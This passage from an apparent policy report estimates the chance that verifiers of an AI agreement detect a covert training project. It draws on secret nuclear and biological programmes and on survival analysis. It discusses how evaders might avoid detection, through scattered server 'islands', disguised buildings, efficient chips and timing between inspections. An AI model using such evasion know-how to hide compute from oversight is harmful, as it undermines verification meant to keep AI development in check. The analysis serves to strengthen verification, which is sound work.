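The moonshot does best when the evaders' technology grows slowly, detecting 99% of attempts. But the calculation stops at year 10, and by the model's equations the evaders pull ahead about four months later. When their technology grows fastest, the moonshot hardly helps. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then do better to restrict the technology or give countries fewer reasons to want a bomb.

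More countries might also try if they expected to succeed. When Allison and Herzog let the rate of attempts rise up to fourfold as the evaders' lead grew, the chance of at least one undetected attempt over the decade rose from 33% to 76% in the fastest scenario. With the moonshot, it was still 59%.

The scores and growth rates are judgements, so the percentages are not forecasts for nuclear weapons, let alone for AI. The model also treats each attempt as detected or missed when it begins, so it can't show whether detection comes in time. At least one reported sensitivity result doesn't match the formula. According to the article, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the number of undetected attempts in the fastest scenarios, but the formula gives a reduction of about 6%.

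The model is more useful for showing which trends to watch, such as algorithmic progress. If AI algorithms improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability halves about every seven and a half months, close to the pace of the fastest scenario. At 50% a year, it halves about every 20 months. Better algorithms let the evader use a smaller cluster, though they don't directly make a cluster of a given size harder to find.

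More efficient chips would also make a cluster less visible to satellites, because it would draw less power. But an evader with a fixed stock of old chips wouldn't benefit. Tracking new chips therefore also helps keep existing clusters detectable.

Detection technology will improve too, though perhaps not as much as its designers hope. Daley points out that better AI analysis lets inspectors learn more from the same data, including secrets unrelated to the agreement. A government that fears exposing such secrets may give inspectors less access.

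The detection rate for large clusters built from old chips could well rise as governments trace more hardware and develop better tools. But the rate for the smallest cluster that could train a dangerous model will probably fall, unless the agreement also slows progress in algorithms.

The trend in the detection rate has little effect on a two-year estimate but a large effect on a ten-year one. Suppose the rate starts at the equivalent of a 20% chance of detection a year. If the rate then falls steadily by a fifth each year, the chance of detection is 30% within two years and 59% within ten, and never exceeds 63%. If the rate instead rises by a fifth each year, the chance is 42% within two years and over 99% within ten.

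The trend also affects what a verifier can conclude from years of finding nothing. If a project exists, the probability of having found nothing is 1 minus the cumulative probability of detection. Suppose the verifier initially puts the chance of a covert project at 10%. With a steady 20% chance of detection each year, finding nothing for two years would lower that estimate to about 7%, and finding nothing for ten years would lower it to about 1%. If the chance of detection started at 20% but fell by a fifth each year, the estimate would still be about 4% after ten years. If the verifier could detect the project only during construction, with a 36% chance of success, the estimate would stay at about 7% after construction ended, however many more years passed.

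## Checking the estimate against secret weapons programmes

The estimates so far are sums of separate judgements about chips, buildings and people. An analyst can check them against projects that governments tried to hide. No covert AI training project on this scale is publicly known, so the closest comparison is with secret weapons programmes, which also need special equipment, suitable buildings and staff who keep quiet.

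### Al Kibar: found just before it could start

In April 2008, American intelligence officials described how they had identified a nuclear reactor that Syria was secretly building at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates. The transcript, *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), shows what they knew at each stage.

The earliest signs were the people involved and the equipment they bought. North Korean nuclear specialists probably began working with senior Syrian officials in 1997, but American analysts understood this only after they received new information in 2001, about the time construction began. In 2002, North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria. By 2003, the analysts thought the cooperation was probably nuclear, but they didn't know what the two countries were building or where.

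In 2005, the analysts received indications that the project was in the Dayr az Zawr region. They searched satellite images of the area and found a large building they couldn't identify. Its outside was already finished, and the builders had added thin walls and a false roof that hid its resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The analysts saw none of the power equipment, ventilation or cooling they would expect at a reactor. Older images didn't help, because the building was already finished in the only good ones.

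In spring 2007, the United States obtained the decisive evidence, dozens of handheld photographs from inside and outside the building, some taken during construction. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to those in the satellite images. By early August, Syria had finished the pipeline and pump house for the cooling water, and the analysts had to assume the reactor could start at any time. Israel destroyed it on 6 September, before Syria had loaded any fuel.

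American officials therefore suspected a nuclear project for about four years before they could identify the building, and Israel then acted within about six months. By the end, the officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but only low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they hadn't found the other facilities such a programme would need. In its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), the White House said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes.

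### Iraq: missed despite inspections

Iraq got much further with a larger project. In 1982, its scientists began working on electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which uses large magnets to separate out the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, describe what United Nations inspectors, including themselves, found after the 1991 Gulf War.

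The purchases revealed little. Any research laboratory could buy the materials and electronics that EMIS needs, and export controls didn't cover them. To avoid suspicion, Iraq ordered the magnets' iron cores from Europe in rough form and machined them into shape at home. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had rejected gaseous diffusion, another way of enriching uranium, partly because they expected the purchases it required to attract attention.

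The scientists developed their machines at Tuwaitha, a declared research centre that IAEA inspectors visited. The inspectors checked only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. They could have called for a special inspection, but the agency had never used that power, and no government had asked it to do so in Iraq.

A Yugoslav firm built the production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and Iraq used the same plans to build a copy at Ash Sharqat. Tarmiya had a 175-megawatt substation, over five times what the 20,000-chip site would draw. But the power came through an underground line, and the plant had no air defences or rows of fences to suggest it was important. The Iraqi military had instead closed off the whole surrounding area.

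During the war, American planners thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. They learned how important it was by accident, after a plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment.

Eight of the 70 planned separators were running by then. Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

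The first inspectors to visit Tarmiya ruled out centrifuges and missiles but couldn't tell what had been in one of the main buildings. During their visit, an Iraqi defector claimed to have worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) project. In June 1991, another team photographed about 100 trucks leaving a military compound with EMIS equipment, and Iraq then declared its enrichment work. In July, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee acknowledged its "lack of intelligence about the Iraqi nuclear programme", according to the Iraq Inquiry's report.

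Other sites escaped notice too. The United States did not bomb Furat, where Iraq made centrifuges, because it "was thought during the war to be a general industrial facility", a Pentagon spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1991). According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation by the US Congress's auditors, war planners listed 21 nuclear, biological and chemical sites, but intelligence agencies had not identified every such facility.

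Iraq also had a faster plan that relied on the gap between inspections. *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraq intended to take its highly enriched reactor fuel after a routine IAEA inspection in November 1990 and have it ready for a weapon by April 1991. According to Baker, Allied bombing ended the plan by accidentally destroying equipment it needed.

Davis and Kay blame the failure to detect EMIS partly on experts' mistaken assumption that the method was too inefficient for anyone to choose. The experts hadn't considered how much modern computer controls could improve it. A verifier of AI agreements could make a similar mistake by assuming that no evader would accept the inefficiency of training on scattered islands.

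### Seven secret projects

The table adds five other cases. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes the North Korean plant, which its owners showed to Hecker and two colleagues. The dates for the American, Soviet and Iranian projects are the commonly cited ones and could be wrong by a year or more. The goal is to start operating for a single plant and to have a usable weapon for the other projects.

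| Project | Began | Found | Years | Stage when found | How others found out | Before the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (found by the Soviet Union) | 1942 | by 1943 | 1 | research and construction | informants | yes |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1973 | 1989 | 16 | production | defector | no |
| Iraq, EMIS | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | first machines running | war, defector, inspections | yes |
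| Iran, Natanz | 2001 | 2002 | 1 | construction | intelligence agencies or dissidents | yes |
| Iran, Fordow | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | construction | intelligence agencies | yes |
| Syria, Al Kibar | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | almost complete | photographs from inside | yes |
| North Korea, enrichment plant | April 2009 | November 2010 | 1.6 | complete | owners showed it | no |

Other states found five of the seven before the projects reached their goals, but discovery didn't always stop the work. The United States finished its bomb, and Iran went on to enrich uranium at both plants.

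Insiders provided important evidence in at least three cases, and someone with access to the building took the photographs of Al Kibar. International inspectors rarely made the initial discovery. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Three of those investigations began mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies, and in the fourth, Iraq, inspectors had special powers because of the war.

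### A rough yearly rate

The simplest way to estimate the discovery rate is to divide the number of discoveries by the total time the projects stayed hidden. The seven projects were hidden for 37.6 years in all, so the rate is 7 / 37.6, or 0.19 a year, which corresponds to a 17% chance of discovery each year.

This is too generous to the searchers because it counts every row as a success. Nobody found the North Korean plant until North Korea chose to show it. Iraq's project came to light only because the country lost a war and had to admit inspectors with unusual powers, which a verifier can't count on.

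The start dates are also debatable. North Korea built its plant in 19 months, but Hecker believes that its enrichment programme began in the 1970s or 1980s. Iran started working on centrifuges around 1985, long before construction began at Natanz. A verifier has therefore had decades to find a programme, but may have had only a year or two to find a particular building.

The date of discovery can be just as unclear, because suspicion often came years before proof. A 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk made Western governments suspect a secret biological weapons programme, but they had no detailed account of it until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its laboratories, defected in 1989. North Korea admitted in June 2009 that it had an enrichment programme, according to Arms Control Today's *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (2010). When Hecker visited in 2010,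 he still expected a couple of dozen centrifuges, but he saw what his hosts said were 2,000.

### Projects that never made the list

The most serious problem is that the table can't include a project that nobody discovered. After his visit, Hecker worried most that North Korea might have another plant of the same size or larger elsewhere. He thought a second plant would be hard to detect, since the one he saw had gone unnoticed in the middle of a well-known nuclear site.

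Baker gives reasons to think that few successful nuclear weapons programmes remain unknown. Governments often want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, which gives them an incentive to announce them. Secret programmes have also come to light after a country's leadership or interests changed, as in South Africa and Libya. An AI evader may have less reason to reveal its success, because a model can be useful while rivals don't know about it. A list of known covert AI projects would therefore probably be less complete than a list of known nuclear programmes.

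Since the 1990s, many countries have accepted stricter IAEA inspections, and Baker knows of no country that built a secret plant for producing nuclear material under these rules. This record is hard to interpret because the rules may have deterred cheating, or inspectors may have missed it.

### How survival analysis handles hidden projects

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Averaging the survival times of only the patients who died would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Survival analysis includes the living patients as censored cases, meaning they survived at least as long as the study observed them.

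For secret projects with a constant hazard rate, the estimate is

λ = d / (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

where d is the number of projects found and each t is the time a project stayed hidden while under observation. Projects that are still hidden add to the total time but not to d.

Suppose 100 secret projects start at the same time, and each has a 5% chance of discovery a year. After ten years, about 40 have been discovered, after an average of roughly 4.6 years. An analyst who looked only at these 40 would calculate a discovery rate of 1/4.6, or about 0.22 a year, which is more than four times too high. The other 60 projects stayed secret for all ten years, which adds 600 years of secrecy to the 184 years from the discovered projects. The correct estimate is therefore 40/784, or about 0.05 a year.

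Iraq and North Korea can be treated as censored in the table, because in both cases the search ended without ordinary methods succeeding. That leaves five discoveries in 37.6 years, a rate of 0.13 per year, which gives a 12% chance of discovery each year. Because there are so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that chance is wide, from 4% to 27%.

The Kaplan–Meier method does not assume a constant rate of discovery. It recalculates the share of projects still hidden each time one is found. Two of the seven projects were found after a year, which leaves 5/7, or 71%. North Korea's plant then drops out of the sample at 1.6 years, leaving four projects. The discovery of Fordow at three years reduces the share to 0.71 × 3/4, or 54%. The discovery of Al Kibar at six years reduces it to 36%. The chance of discovery is therefore 29% within two years and 64% within six, compared with 23% and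 55% at a constant rate of 12% a year.

Both methods assume that censoring has nothing to do with how well hidden a project is. They also need to know that the censored projects exist, so they can't correct for projects that nobody knows about. An analyst has to guess how many there are and see how much the answer changes. Each row below makes one change to the 12% estimate:

| Change | Chance of discovery each year |
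|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Count Iraq and North Korea as found | 17% |
| Stop the clock at serious suspicion (Soviet Union 1979, Syria 2003) | 19% |
| Start the clock with the wider programme (Syria 1997, Iran's centrifuges 1985, North Korea about 1980) | 6% |
| Add two unknown projects, each hidden for 20 years | 6% |

The record therefore supports a yearly chance somewhere around 5–20%, with no good reason to prefer a precise figure.

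### Which way the differences between nuclear and AI projects point

Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can collect, and Baker reports that the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three suspected sites in Iran. AI chips leave no radioactive traces, so an inspector who reached a data centre after the evader had removed the chips would have nothing similar to test. This lowers the chance of proof considerably, but the chance of finding a site much less, because intelligence tips led inspectors to at least some of the Iranian sites, and Al Kibar had not yet produced any radiation when analysts identified it.

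The concentration of chip production, by contrast, raises the estimate, mostly for the state project. Iraq bought its centrifuge materials, including 300 tons of aluminium tubing and controlled products such as high-strength steel, from a wide variety of Western suppliers. Nobody could have calculated how much was missing from the world's supply of these materials, but a verifier can try to do that with AI chips. An evader also can't order an unfinished chip and machine it at home.

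Several of the nuclear sites looked like ordinary buildings, as data centres can. Furat passed for a factory, and North Korea installed its centrifuges in an old fuel-rod workshop that Hecker had visited in 2008. The historical detection rate already reflects this difficulty, so lowering it again for large AI sites would count the difficulty twice. The estimate should be lower, however, for islands inside other businesses.

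A shorter project is less likely to be detected before it finishes, even if the yearly chance of detection is the same. Al Kibar took about six years to build. If Syria had built it in 44 months, the length of the single site's schedule, it would have finished in 2004 or 2005, about two years before analysts identified the reactor.

Satellite imagery has improved, which raises the estimated chance of detection. Allison and Herzog note that commercial satellites now take high-resolution pictures every day. Daily images would probably have shown the reactor hall at Al Kibar before the false walls went up. The gain is smaller for data centres, which lack a reactor's distinctive shape early in construction. Better pictures also wouldn't have revealed what North Korea had put inside an existing building.

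Accounting for staffing lowers the estimate. Davis and Kay put Iraq's workforce at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers, many times the 300 to 3,000 people assumed for the AI projects, yet the decisive defector appeared only after the war. If all 27,000 had known the secret for nine years, the higher of Grimes's two leak rates would imply about 60 leaks and the lower rate about one. Iraq's experience is therefore a reason to prefer the lower rate for authoritarian states.

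Who is hiding the project could matter more than any of these. Iraq, Syria, Iran and North Korea were fairly weak states that powerful intelligence services were already watching. The Soviet Union, the closest match in the table to a major power hiding a project from its rivals, kept its biological weapons programme hidden for 16 years. This lowers the estimated chance of detecting a covert project run by the United States or China.

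### Comparing the record with the three reference projects

The table below applies the historical rate to the period before each project's detection deadline. Its last column gives the earlier stage-by-stage estimates for a verifier without access to meters or buildings.

| | Months until the deadline | At 12% a year | At 4–27% a year | Stage-by-stage estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 24 | 23% | 8–46% | 0–16% |
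| Single site | 38 | 34% | 13–63% | 12–61% |
| State project | 25 | 24% | 9–48% | 44–90% |

The two ranges are almost identical for the single site. This is partly luck, because both ranges are wide and the stage estimates include several guesses, but it suggests that those guesses are not wildly wrong.

The estimated chance of detecting the islands is lower than the historical detection rate. This makes sense because all seven past projects had at least one large or specialised site, whereas an island is a pair of servers inside someone else's building.

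The estimate for the state project is harder to defend, since it barely overlaps with the historical range. Concentrated chip production, better imagery and the project's size (800 megawatts, more than four times the capacity of Tarmiya's substation) justify some of the difference. But most of the estimate's lower end comes from satellites, and analysts had pictures of the building at Al Kibar without knowing what it was. Halving the satellite contribution to allow for this would reduce the estimate from 44–90% to about 34–81%. An analyst who still used a figure near the top of that range would have to explain why a major power would hide its project less well than Syria did.
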